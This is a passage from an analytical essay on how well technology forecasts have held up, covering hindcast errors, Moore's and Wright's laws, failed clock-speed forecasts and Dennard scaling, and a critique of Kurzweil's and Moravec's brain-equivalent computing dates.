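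There is some evidence that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years. Less data is available at those horizons, but a forecaster who extends a trend for several decades should probably expect to be too optimistic more often than too pessimistic.

Forecast errors shrank as the window of past data grew from 4 yearly changes to 16, roughly as they should if each technology's drift is constant. Across many technologies, a recent change of pace is usually noise, so discarding old data does more harm than good on average. But old data can also hide a real change, as Koomey's full record hid the recent slowdown in energy efficiency, so a forecaster looking at one technology still has to judge whether its change of pace is an exception.

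The choice of technologies probably makes the results look somewhat better than a real forecaster could have managed. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, because their costs showed no statistically significant fall over the full record. Someone forecasting from five years of data would not have known which technologies to drop. But many products, such as televisions, also changed in quality over the years, and Farmer and Lafond expect that cleaner measurements would improve the forecasts.

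They applied the method to solar panels, whose cost had been falling by about 10% a year. Their central forecast was that this would continue. Unlike a trend line alone, the method also gave a probability, about 5%, that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

### Moore's law and its rivals

Farmer and Lafond extrapolate cost against time, but time might be the wrong variable. Costs may fall because manufacturers gain experience or build bigger factories, and time may only happen to correlate with both. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data.

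| Law | What the cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Moore | Time |
| Wright | Cumulative production, meaning all units made so far |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production up to the previous year |
| Goddard | Annual production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production |

Theodore Wright proposed his law in 1936 after studying the cost of aeroplanes. Under Wright's law, cost is proportional to x^(−w), where x is cumulative production and w is a constant, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by the same percentage. People often explain this as learning by doing. Goddard's law has the same form but uses annual production, so it describes economies of scale.

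Nagy and colleagues fitted each formula by regression to all the data before a given date and forecast the years after it. They dropped Nordhaus's combined formula from the final comparison because it fitted past data well but gave poor forecasts, which is typical of formulas with too many adjustable constants. The other five performed similarly. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, followed closely by Moore's law, which had slightly larger errors at long horizons. Goddard's law was worse at short horizons, which suggests that accumulated experience matters in addition to scale.

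Nagy and colleagues report that the errors of all five laws grew by about 2.5% a year. They measured error by taking the logarithm of the ratio between the actual and forecast cost, ignoring its sign, and then taking the square root, so the 2.5% isn't a percentage error in the cost. They chose the square root because it grows in a nearly straight line with the forecast horizon. For the five laws, it starts at between 0.16 and 0.19 and rises by 0.024 to 0.028 a year.

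Squaring the root error and raising 10 to that power converts it back to a ratio of costs. The base is 10 because the paper's charts imply base-10 logarithms. With a middling starting value of 0.175 and yearly increase of 0.025, the root error at 10 years is 0.425. Its square is 0.18, so a typical forecast is off by a factor of 10^0.18, or about 1.5. At 20 years the factor is 2.9, whereas an error that compounded at 2.5% a year would reach only 1.6.

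These are typical errors for a mixed group that includes very steady products such as beer and refined sugar. Errors differ about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, so the error of an individual forecast depends much more on the technology than on whether the forecast uses Moore's law or Wright's.

Nagy and colleagues explain the near tie with an argument Devendra Sahal made in 1979. If cost falls exponentially at rate μ and cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, then cost is also a power of cumulative production, with w = μ/g, and Moore's law and Wright's law give the same forecasts. For example, if cumulative production doubles every three years and cost falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year, then cost falls by about 26% with each doubling. Production grew roughly exponentially for almost every technology in the database, and the measured values of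 w were close to those given by Sahal's formula.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found the same overlap in individual forecasts, where the errors from the two laws nearly always had the same sign and a similar size. Agreement between the two laws is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is right.

Over a century, the difference between Moore's law and Wright's law could matter a great deal, because Wright's law ties falling costs to repeated doublings of production instead of to time. Production that doubled every three years would grow ten-billionfold in a century, which few industries could manage. If production growth slows, Wright's law implies that costs will fall more slowly, but Moore's implies no change. Nagy and colleagues could not test this because their database has too few technologies whose production departed from exponential growth.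 They suspect that Moore's law would do significantly worse over longer horizons, partly because evidence suggests that computing progress sped up over the twentieth century instead of keeping a constant rate.

### How far ahead the tests reach

These results can be read fairly optimistically. Farmer and Lafond did not model trend breaks, but several trends in their data broke during the hindcasts, so the measured errors already include the effects. Forecasts over one or two decades still had errors of a predictable size. Some experts have done worse. Farmer and Lafond point out that for several decades, forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three.

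The evidence thins out quickly for forecasts more than 20 years ahead. Farmer and Lafond call their 20-year cut-off somewhat arbitrary, and in an appendix they extend the test to 73 years and report little change in the results. Based on the lengths of their series, the extension adds 1,821 forecasts from only six products, and 1,431 of these are for the price of milk in the United States. Transistors and DRAM together account for 144, none more than 32 years ahead. All the forecasts more than 34 years ahead are for milk. Its cost fell by about 2% a year, so it is a poor stand-in for a technology whose cost halves every 17 months.

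No record of modern computing is long enough to test a century-long forecast against past data, and the available tests can't show which error formula to extend that far. The logarithm of the error eventually grows in proportion to the horizon in the random-walk formula, but it grows with the square of the horizon in Nagy and colleagues' formula. The two formulas fit short records about equally well but diverge over a century.

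Economic data with longer records give some reason for caution. Lunsford and West (2024) tested six forecasting models on ten macroeconomic variables from several countries. For variables that wander without returning to a fixed level, a random walk gave reasonably accurate forecast ranges at 10 and 25 years, but none of the models did at 50 years. Technology costs may behave differently, but there is no obvious reason to think they are easier to forecast.

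The tests also cover only unit cost, but computing forecasters extrapolate other quantities too. Farmer and Lafond's early work suggested that production departs from exponential growth more systematically than cost does. Training compute depends heavily on how much hardware developers buy, so it probably resembles production more than cost in this respect. An error band based on transistor costs could therefore be too narrow for training compute, even over ten years.

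*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews more recent work from the same research group, which has extended to the spread of technologies. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) presents a tested method for forecasting technologies that follow an S-curve. Its median forecast is that solar panels will supply about 85 petawatt-hours a year worldwide by 2050, with a 90% range from 18 to 290. Even with a method built for the purpose, the top of the range is about 16 times the bottom for a forecast less than 25 years ahead.

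## Moore's law and clock speed, 1965 to the present

Moore's law and rising clock speeds both came from shrinking transistors, and forecasters extended both trends in much the same way. Gordon Moore revised his estimate of the doubling time once, from one year to two, and the new rate has roughly held for fifty years. Forecasts of clock speed failed within about five years, although the engineers who made them had already identified the problem that would stop clock speeds from rising.

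### From yearly to two-yearly doubling

In 1965 Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, wanted to know how many components a manufacturer should put on a chip to minimize the cost of each one. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging, but it also raises the chance that a flaw ruins the whole chip, so the cost per component is lowest at an intermediate number. *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (Moore, 1965) put this number at 50 and reported that it had roughly doubled every year.

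Moore drew his line through five points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. He forecast 65,000 components per chip for 1975, which matches the 65,536 given by sixteen yearly doublings from a single component in 1959. He was therefore extrapolating eleven years ahead from five years of growth. Under Farmer and Lafond's random-walk formula, error in the estimated growth rate would account for more than two-thirds of the variance of such a forecast.

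Moore also checked that such a chip was physically possible. With the manufacturing precision of 1965, its components would fit into a quarter of a square inch, so the forecast didn't depend on a new way of printing circuits. The forecast was fairly accurate. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in the decade instead of the predicted ten, which makes the forecast too high by a factor of two, or about a year early.

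Ten years later, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) broke the growth since 1959 into its causes. The largest chips had grown about 20-fold in area, and finer lines had packed their components about 32 times as densely. Together these explain a 640-fold increase, but yearly doubling had produced an increase of about 65,000-fold. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to clever design, which had contributed more than either larger chips or finer lines.

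The densest memory chips were already close to the practical maximum, and Moore thought that better packing could add at most another factor of four. But he expected chip area and line width to keep improving as before. He therefore forecast that by the end of the decade complexity would double about every two years. His figures imply slightly faster growth, since a 640-fold increase over 16 years is a doubling every 1.7 years.

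Transistor counts kept doubling about every two years, but not quite for the reasons Moore gave. His 20-fold growth in chip area works out at about 21% a year. At that rate, chips would have passed 858 square millimetres by about 1994, but even in 2005 chipmaking equipment could not print a larger area in one exposure. Area grew much more slowly. Pat Gelsinger of Intel reports in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001) that the company's leading processors grew by only 7% a year in area while their transistor counts doubled every 1.96 years. Their density must therefore have risen by about 33% a year, compared with the 24% that Moore had attributed to finer lines. The comparison is loose because Moore's data included memory chips, but slower growth in area and faster growth in density seem to have roughly cancelled out.

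Revising the doubling time from one year to two lowers a fifty-year projection by a factor of about 34 million. Over that period, doubling every year multiplies a quantity by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 2²⁵, or about 34 million. If the number of components on a chip had doubled every year from 65,000 in 1975, it would have reached about 7 × 10¹⁹ in 2025, or roughly 10,000 for every atom on the surface of the largest chip that equipment can print.

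### Whether the two-year rate still holds

Our World in Data's processor series starts in 1971. Doubling that year's transistor count every two years gives 77 billion for 2021, fairly close to the actual 58 billion.

Whether the number of transistors on a chip still doubles every two years depends on how "chip" is defined. Nvidia's H100 processor of 2022 has 80 billion transistors on one piece of silicon. Its successor Blackwell, which Nvidia announced in 2024, has 208 billion, close to the 219 billion expected from doubling every two years since 1971. But Blackwell consists of two pieces of silicon in one package, each near the maximum printable size. The number of transistors per package rose 2.6-fold in two years, while the number per piece of silicon rose only 1.3-fold. Density can't have risen much more than that, because the H100 was also close to the maximum size.

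In Gelsinger's data, transistor density was already growing more slowly than transistor count. Density grew 33% a year, doubling every 2.4 years, and chip area grew 7% a year, which accounted for the rest of the growth in count. At 7% a year, chip area would multiply by about 30 over fifty years, but a single piece of silicon can't grow beyond the largest area that can be printed. Manufacturers can still raise the count by joining several pieces together, but this costs more than getting the same number of transistors by shrinking them.

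Cost per transistor is arguably the measure closest to Moore's original question, but it is the hardest to check because companies publish transistor counts far more readily than manufacturing costs. Doubling the density halves the cost per transistor only if a given area of silicon costs the same to process as before. If the processing cost rises by 40%, the cost per transistor falls by only 30%. ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2005), from the semiconductor industry's long-range planning document, reports that the capital cost of a factory rose from $50 million in the 1980s to over $3 billion in 2005.

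The estimated doubling time also depends on which chips are counted. The same document forecast that transistor counts on high-performance processors would double only every three years, from 1.1 billion in 2005 to 35 billion in 2020. Our World in Data's trend line rises faster, from about 250 million in 2005 to 43 billion in 2020. The 2020 figures are close because the roadmap's slower growth started from a value about four times as high. Someone who follows only the largest server chips could reasonably conclude that doubling has taken closer to three years.

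### Forecasts of 10 GHz and beyond

Clock speed grew unevenly before anyone forecast 10 GHz. Gelsinger describes rapid early growth, a flat period from the mid-1980s, and then a 50-fold rise over the decade to 2001. In 1989 Intel extrapolated twenty years of data to predict that a processor in 2000 would have 50 million transistors and run at over 250 MHz. Intel's Pentium 4, launched in November 2000, had 42 million transistors and ran at 1,500 MHz. The transistor forecast was about right, but the clock forecast was too low by a factor of six.

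Intel's next forecasts were too high rather than too low. AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt* described the company's vision of desktop computers in 2005. In February 2001 Gelsinger predicted that a processor in 2010 would have a billion transistors and run at 20 to 30 GHz. A year later he expected the typical desktop computer of 2010 to run at 30 GHz, according to Route Fifty's *Intel exec* (2002). Shortly before Intel launched a 3 GHz Pentium 4, IT World Canada reported that he had lowered the 2010 figure to 15 GHz. *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems*, a textbook chapter written when the fastest processors ran at slightly above 3 GHz, also anticipated 10 GHz within five years.

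Intel's top desktop processor of early 2010, the Core i7-980X, had 1.17 billion transistors and a maximum clock speed of 3.6 GHz. Gelsinger's 2001 forecast was within 20% on transistor count but about six to eight times too high on clock speed.

His forecast of a rise from 1.5 GHz to between 20 and 30 GHz in ten years implied a doubling every 2.3 to 2.7 years. In the 1990s, clock speeds had risen 50-fold in ten years, doubling every 1.8 years. He had therefore allowed for a slowdown, but the actual one was much larger.

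The industry published forecasts in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which trade associations from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States revised every two years. Design & Reuse (2001) gives the clock speeds from the 1999 edition. Kahng (2002), who chaired the design group for the 2001 edition, presents that edition's clock speeds in *ITRS-2001 Overview*. The later figures come from the ITRS *Executive Summary* (2007).

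| Target year | 1999 edition (GHz) | 2001 edition (GHz) | 2007 edition (GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2.1 | 1.7 | – |
| 2005 | 4.2 | 5.2 | – |
| 2007 | – | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| 2010 | – | 11.5 | 5.9 |
| 2013 | – | 19.3 | 7.3 |
| 2016 | – | 28.8 | 9.2 |
| 2022 | – | – | 14.3 |

Between 1999 and 2001, the contributors lowered the starting clock speed but raised the growth rate for 2001 to 2005 from 19% a year to 32%, which increased the forecast for 2005. For the years after 2007, the 2001 edition assumed growth of about 17% a year, roughly the rate at which individual transistors were getting faster. The 2005 edition also tied clock speed to transistor speed. In 2007 the design group cut the growth rate to about 8% a year, citing the recent slowdown and a power limit of 200 watts per chip.

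That revision lowered the forecast for 2016 by a factor of three, from 28.8 GHz to 9.2 GHz. A lower starting value for 2007 accounted for a factor of 1.4, and slower growth over the next nine years for a factor of 2.2. Starting from the lower 2007 value of 4.7 GHz but keeping the growth rate of 17% a year would have given a forecast of about 51 GHz for 2022, instead of 14.3 GHz.

Even the lower forecast was much too high. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz in late 2004, and its i9-14900KS reached 6.2 GHz in 2024, though only in short bursts. Clock speed therefore grew about 2.5% a year, a rate that would double it every 27 years. The contributors had halved their forecast growth rate, but the actual rate was about a seventh of their earlier figure.

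These numbers were partly targets. Kahng lists "requirement" against "prediction" among the tensions in writing the roadmap, and many entries were requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet. The foreword to ITRS (2001) praises earlier roadmaps for giving researchers clear targets. A company might reasonably aim for 28.8 GHz without thinking it likely. But a forecast of computing power based on the roadmap would have been wrong by the same amount whatever its contributors intended.

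### Why clock speed stopped rising

A transistor uses energy each time it switches because it has to charge a small capacitance. The power it uses is roughly

P = C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance, V is the supply voltage and f is the switching frequency. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor, a rule that people now call Dennard scaling.

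Suppose a transistor's dimensions and voltage both fall to 0.7 times their old values, as in a typical new generation of chips. Its capacitance also falls to 0.7 times its old value, and it can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Its power falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. Its area also halves, so a chip of the same size can hold twice as many transistors, running 1.4 times as fast, and give off no more heat than before. Moore had similarly argued in 1965 that shrinking a circuit would let it run faster at the same power per unit area.

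Dennard scaling works only while the voltage keeps falling. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold, and engineers have to lower this threshold along with the supply voltage to keep the transistor fast. But as the threshold falls, the current leaking through the transistor when it is off rises steeply. Tables that Kahng presents show that, to reach 28.8 GHz in 2016, the roadmap required the supply voltage to fall from 1.2 volts to 0.4 and the threshold to fall from 0.19 volts almost to zero. Leakage would have risen a thousandfold, but designers kept the supply voltage at around 1 volt.

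Kahng noted that the voltage was already falling to 0.85 times its previous value with each generation, instead of 0.7 times. With that figure, the formula gives each transistor 0.7 × 0.85² × 1.4, or about 0.72, of its former power. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, so the heat per unit area rises by nearly half each generation and would be about seven times as high after five. To keep the heat constant, designers would have to reduce the clock speed by about 3% a generation, but they could go on doubling the number of transistors. Real chips followed roughly that path. The same loss of voltage scaling probably explains much of the slower improvement in energy efficiency after 2000.

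Clock speed was also losing another source of growth. Kahng explains that it had doubled with each generation because transistors became 1.4 times as fast and designers cut the number of logic steps in each clock cycle by a factor of 1.4. The cuts could not continue for long, because each cycle needs time for some useful work as well as for passing the result on. So even with perfect voltage scaling, growth per generation would have fallen from a factor of 2 to 1.4.

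The forecasters understood most of this. In the paper that predicted 20 to 30 GHz, Gelsinger also showed that power use would become prohibitive if existing trends continued, and concluded that "business as usual" would not work. Design & Reuse's *Intel unveils 'building blocks' for 10-GHz processors* described Intel as scrambling to reduce power consumption, but still predicted that it would ship chips of 10 to 20 GHz by the end of the decade. Forecasters seem to have assumed that engineers would solve the heat problem as they had solved earlier ones. The industry's record made that assumption reasonable, but it was wrong.

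Gelsinger also anticipated the shift to multiple cores. He cited Pollack's rule, an observation by an Intel colleague that doubling a processor's area makes it only about 1.4 times as fast. On suitable software, two smaller processors on one chip can do nearly twice the work. By September 2004, Intel was presenting dual-core and multi-core chips as a turning point for the industry, according to its *Keynote Transcript*.

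### Forecasts that Moore's law would slow down

Forecasters have often underestimated how fast chipmakers could shrink transistors, although they overestimated clock speed.

In 1994 the American roadmap that preceded the ITRS forecast that features would shrink to 0.7 times their size every three years. Kahng shows that they shrank by that much every two years. Each such step doubles the number of components that fit into a given area. Over the roadmap's 15-year horizon, three-year steps give a 32-fold increase in density and two-year steps a 181-fold increase, so a one-year error in the length of each step would have made the density forecast too low by a factor of almost six.

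The 2001 contributors again expected memory chips to return to a three-year pace, and Kahng added, "so we have said before". The contributors forecast a three-year pace again in 2005. Yet Bob Doering of Texas Instruments, who represented the American industry on the roadmap committee, called that year's proposals "significantly more aggressive" than earlier ones on several measures of shrinkage, according to *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005). The contributors repeatedly underestimated how quickly features would shrink, in the same years that they overestimated clock speed.

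But a forecaster who ignored every warning because of these false alarms would have been badly wrong about clock speed. Unlike the failed forecasts of slower shrinkage, the warnings about heat came with a formula for how power use would change if voltage stopped falling, and the voltage data were already available in 2001.

Intel's predictions about Moore's law have been more accurate than its clock speed forecasts, but the company has an obvious interest in expressing confidence in the law. Gelsinger said in 2001 that nothing fundamental would stop it for at least a decade, and he was right. In 2002 he extended this to another 25 or 30 years, a period that ends between 2027 and 2032. Intel's *Press Kit* later quoted the company's Ann Kelleher as confident of maintaining the law "for the next decade or longer", with advanced packaging as one of the methods. If joining several pieces of silicon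 counts as progress under Moore's law, the transistor count can keep doubling for some time after density and cost per transistor have begun improving more slowly.

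## Kurzweil's and Moravec's dates for a brain's worth of computing at $1,000

Forecasts of transistor counts and clock speeds follow one kind of chip for a decade or two. By contrast, around 2000 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec each traced how much computing $1,000 could buy, from the mechanical calculators of 1900 to the personal computers of the 1990s. They then extended the trend until it reached an estimate of the human brain's computing power. Both arrived at dates in the 2020s. Kurzweil published his formula, so anyone can change one of its constants and recompute his dates.

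### Kurzweil's formula

Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Steady exponential growth would have put them on a straight line on his logarithmic chart, but they curved upwards. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. He matched the data with this formula:

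calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × (20.4/6)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

In 1900 the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, so $1,000 buys 10⁻⁵ calculations per second, or roughly one a day. In 2000 it is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, which gives 2.5 billion a second. The constants 6 and 20.4 are therefore the number of orders of magnitude by which computing per $1,000 exceeds 10⁻¹¹ calculations per second in 1900 and 2000. That number multiplies by 3.4 every hundred years. So does the growth rate of computing per $1,000, which rises by about 1.2% a year. The doubling time shrinks from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and 11 months in 2023.

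Kurzweil derives this shape from a small model, which he sets out most clearly in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Let V be computing power per dollar, W the knowledge of how to build computers, and N the resources that people devote to computing. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the computing available. With constant resources, dW/dt = c₂V, and both quantities grow exponentially. If resources also grow exponentially, N = c₃e^(c₄t), then

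dW/dt = c₂NV, so W = W₀ × exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄) × e^(c₄t))

which is a double exponential. All of the acceleration in this model comes from growing budgets, and the growth rate of computing rises exactly as fast as the budgets do. That is hard to square with the fitted formula, which would need spending on computing to grow by only 1.2% a year. Moore's figures had the chip industry's share of world output doubling about every six years. If N grew that fast, the doubling time of computing would halve every six years, instead of every 57 years as in the formula. So the model offers a reason for the curve to bend upwards, but it doesn't explain how much.

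To turn the curve into dates, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. This gave 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one brain, and he took the human race to be 10 billion brains. Solving his formula for the year gives

year = 1900 + 100 × ln((log₁₀ S + 11)/6) / ln 3.4

where S is the required number of calculations per second per $1,000. One brain for $1,000 comes out at 2023.8. One brain for a cent, which is the same as 100,000 brains for $1,000, comes out at 2037.6. The whole human race costs $1,000 at 2049.3 and one cent at 2059.6. Kurzweil's dates were 2023, 2037, 2049 and 2059, so he seems simply to have dropped the fractions.

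### Changing one constant

Suppose the formula's value for 2000 was too high by a factor of two, which is well within the usual spread between machines sold in the same year. Correcting it lowers the constant from 20.4 to 20.1. Because this constant also sets the growth rate, the error grows beyond a factor of two after 2000.

The third column of the table shows the result. The last column instead lowers the floor from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻¹⁴ but keeps Kurzweil's values for 1900 and 2000, so 6 becomes 9 and 20.4 becomes 23.4.

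| Year | Kurzweil's constants | 20.1 instead of 20.4 | Floor of 10⁻¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁹ (2 times lower) | 2.5 × 10⁹ (the same) |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ (3 times lower) | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ (8 times lower) |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ (6 times lower) | 2.4 × 10²³ (600 times lower) |
| 2100 | 2.3 × 10⁵⁸ | 2.2 × 10⁵⁶ (about 100 times lower) | 6.9 × 10⁴⁶ (300 billion times lower) |

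The floor is the more worrying constant, because no machine was ever anywhere near it and it matters only through the curvature of the line. Between 1900 and 2000 the two curves never differ by more than a factor of three. Historical data of this kind could hardly tell them apart, yet by 2049 they disagree by a factor of 600. (The values for 2100 are there to show the sensitivity. Physical limits probably rule all of them out.)

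The dates move much less. With 20.1, $1,000 buys one brain's worth of computing in 2025 instead of 2023, and the whole human race's worth in 2051 instead of 2049. With the lower floor, those dates become 2027 and 2057.

Kurzweil anticipated part of this, writing that even if his estimate of the brain was wrong by orders of magnitude, the dates would shift by only a few years. By 2005 he had halved the estimate to 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which moves the first date from 2023.8 to 2022.9, and the dates in his appendix stayed at 2023, 2037 and 2049. He also estimated that a simulation that captured the important nonlinear behaviour of every neuron and connection would need about 10¹⁹ calculations per second. This is a thousand times the 2005 estimate, but it delays the first date by less than nine years, to 2031.

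So the claim that Kurzweil's dates are robust to errors about the brain is correct if his formula is, but it depends on computing growth really accelerating. Underestimating the brain's computing by a factor of a thousand would delay the dates by less than nine years only because the formula has computing doubling in less than a year by the 2020s. If computing doubled every two years, the same error would delay them by twenty years.

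### What $1,000 bought in 2023

For 2023 the formula gives 1.1 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second per $1,000. Whether real hardware came close depends partly on what counts as a calculation. Modern processors can work with 32-, 16- or 8-bit numbers, and they handle the shorter, less precise ones faster. Many also have units that only multiply matrices, which is most of the computation in running a neural network. Some of these units can double their speed on "sparse" data, where half the numbers in each small block are zero and the chip skips them.

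The prices and speeds in the table come from *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, the 2023 forum post that described Kurzweil's trend as intact, and from the replies to it. The RX 7600 and RTX 4090 are consumer graphics cards that cost $270 and $1,600. The H100 is a datacentre chip that cost about $30,600.

| Processor and arithmetic | Peak operations per second per $1,000 | Shortfall from the formula |
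|---|---|---|
| H100, 32-bit | 2.2 × 10¹² | 4,900-fold |
| RTX 4090, 32-bit | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 210-fold |
| RX 7600, 32-bit | 8.0 × 10¹³ | 135-fold |
| H100, 8-bit, sparse | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 83-fold |
| RTX 4090, 16-bit | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 52-fold |
| RTX 4090, 8-bit | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 26-fold |
| RTX 4090, 8-bit, sparse | 8.3 × 10¹⁴ | 13-fold |

The forecast was too high by a factor of 135 on the best 32-bit figure and by a factor of 13 on the most generous 8-bit figure. Adjusting for inflation since 2001 would divide each factor by about 1.7. Other adjustments would increase them, because the figures are peak rates, which real programs seldom reach, and cover the price of the processor alone, whereas Kurzweil's chart shows calculators and computers. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) cites a Dell computer that cost $809 in late 2005, of which the processor accounted for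 $218.

32-bit arithmetic is probably the fairest basis for comparing progress over time. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses it throughout for consistency, while noting that newer chips often support faster, less precise formats. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* criticises "Huang's law", a claim of very fast progress in Nvidia's chips, for comparing 16-bit arithmetic on old chips with 4-bit arithmetic on new ones. This nearly doubles the measured progress, and such gains can't continue for long because a number format has a limited number of bits that can be removed. For imitating a brain, though, 8-bit arithmetic may be adequate, since nobody has shown that simulating a synapse requires 32 bits.

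Kurzweil wrote that his figures from 2000 onwards assumed "neural net connection calculations", which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones, particularly on analog electronics under digital control. Chipmakers did build hardware for this kind of calculation, as he expected, but the saving has been smaller. An RTX 4090 does 8-bit matrix arithmetic 8 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, or 16 times as fast on sparse data.

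It isn't clear how the factor of 100 enters the forecast. The formula has no hundredfold step at 2000, and it yields all four dates without adjustment. If the target were conventional calculations, which cost a hundred times more, the first date would slip to 2029. Alternatively, the curve might describe conventional calculations up to 2000 and neural ones afterwards. Conventional hardware would then have needed only 1.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per $1,000 in 2023, which the RX 7600 nearly reached. But to get there from 2.5 × 10⁹ in 2000, conventional computing would have to double every 1.5 years, which is slower than the 1.2 years in the formula for 2000. Contrary to the theory, growth would have stopped accelerating just as the forecast began.

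### The argument over whether the trend is intact

The forum post added one point, the RX 7600, to Kurzweil's chart and described it as essentially on trend. Kurzweil's printed formula gives a value 135 times higher. The formula rises by 21 orders of magnitude from 1900 to 2023, so a shortfall of about two orders of magnitude probably looked like ordinary scatter on the chart.

Much of the discussion below the post was about which operations to count. The post's table listed the two graphics cards under 8-bit arithmetic but gave their 32-bit speeds, while it gave the H100's sparse 8-bit speed. The H100 led on those figures. One commenter pointed out that the RTX 4090 was far ahead of the H100 on operations per dollar when the same kind of arithmetic was used for both chips. He added that benchmark results matter more than either number because they also depend on memory and how fast data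 can move.

Another commenter blamed Nvidia's profits for the shortfall. Citing reported margins of 80 to 90%, he argued that if chips became a commodity, price-performance would improve by an order of magnitude, to over 10¹⁵ operations per second per $1,000. The former chip designer who had doubted the acceleration replied with figures from company accounts. Nvidia made an operating profit of $33 billion on $61 billion of revenue in the year to January 2024, so giving up all of it would have improved its price-performance by a factor of about 2.2. AMD, which makes the RX 7600, made only $0.4 billion on $23 billion, so it had almost no profit to give up, and its card was already the cheapest source of 32-bit arithmetic in the comparison. The reported margins also seem to exclude the research and development needed for new chips.

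The target drew a stronger objection than the curve did. One respondent thought 200 calculations per second per connection was too high and suggested a figure below 10, which would cut the brain estimate by at least a factor of ten. With a target of 10¹⁵, the RTX 4090's sparse 8-bit figure falls just short, so "a brain for $1,000 in 2023" becomes a near miss instead of a clear one. The verdict on the price-performance curve stays the same because it doesn't depend on the brain estimate.

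Kurzweil has kept his two best-known dates. In a talk in March 2025, the year after he published *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he again forecast human-level AI by 2029 and a millionfold expansion of human intelligence by 2045, according to the transcript in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025). Those dates concern AI and its effects, so a missed forecast of hardware prices neither confirms nor refutes them. But he also put the improvement in price-performance since 1939 at 75 quadrillion-fold, which is 56 doublings in 86 years, or one every 1.5 years. His 2001 formula gives about 14 times as much improvement for the same period. From the formula's value for 2000 to the RX 7600 in 2023, the average doubling time is also about 1.5 years. If computing were still accelerating, price-performance should have doubled much faster in this later period than it has on average since 1939.

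### Moravec's retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec reached a similar date from a much lower estimate of the brain's computing power. He started from the retina, one of the few pieces of nervous tissue whose function engineers had reproduced. It detects edges and motion at a million points, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Kurzweil's 2001 estimate is 200 times higher.

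Kurzweil counted events at connections between neurons, whereas Moravec estimated how much computing an efficient program would need to do the same job as a piece of neural tissue. Moravec said his figure was probably too low for simulating actual neurons. The weak point of his method is the assumption that the rest of the brain works like the retina, whose function is unusually simple.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. That may be so, but the check is weak because nothing apart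 from the match itself supports a thirtieth rather than a third or a three-hundredth.

Moravec chose $1,000 because a machine that does what people do makes economic sense only if it costs less than people. His data, in MIPS per $1,000 since 1900, showed a thousandfold gain by 1940 and a millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980. Doubling times had shrunk from two years after the war to 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. He forecast that suitable machines would appear in the 2020s and that home computers would be powerful enough before 2030. He knew of engineers' warnings about heat and shrinking transistors but gave them little weight, because similar warnings in the mid-1970s had proved wrong.

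Moravec's forecast was fairly accurate, given his own estimate of the brain's computing power. Grace (2015) estimated that a billion floating-point operations per second cost $3 in 2015, compared with about $1 on his trend line. Under the conversion she used, his estimate for the brain is about 4.3 × 10¹³ floating-point operations per second. Two RX 7600 graphics cards supplied that in 2023 for $540.

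Moravec also estimated that the brain stores about 100 million megabytes, and he argued that useful computers have always needed about a megabyte of memory for every MIPS. Two RX 7600s have 16 gigabytes between them, roughly 6,000 times too little. So by 2023 $1,000 could buy the speed he estimated for the brain, at least on paper, but far less than the brain's memory at that speed.

### How the assumptions offset each other

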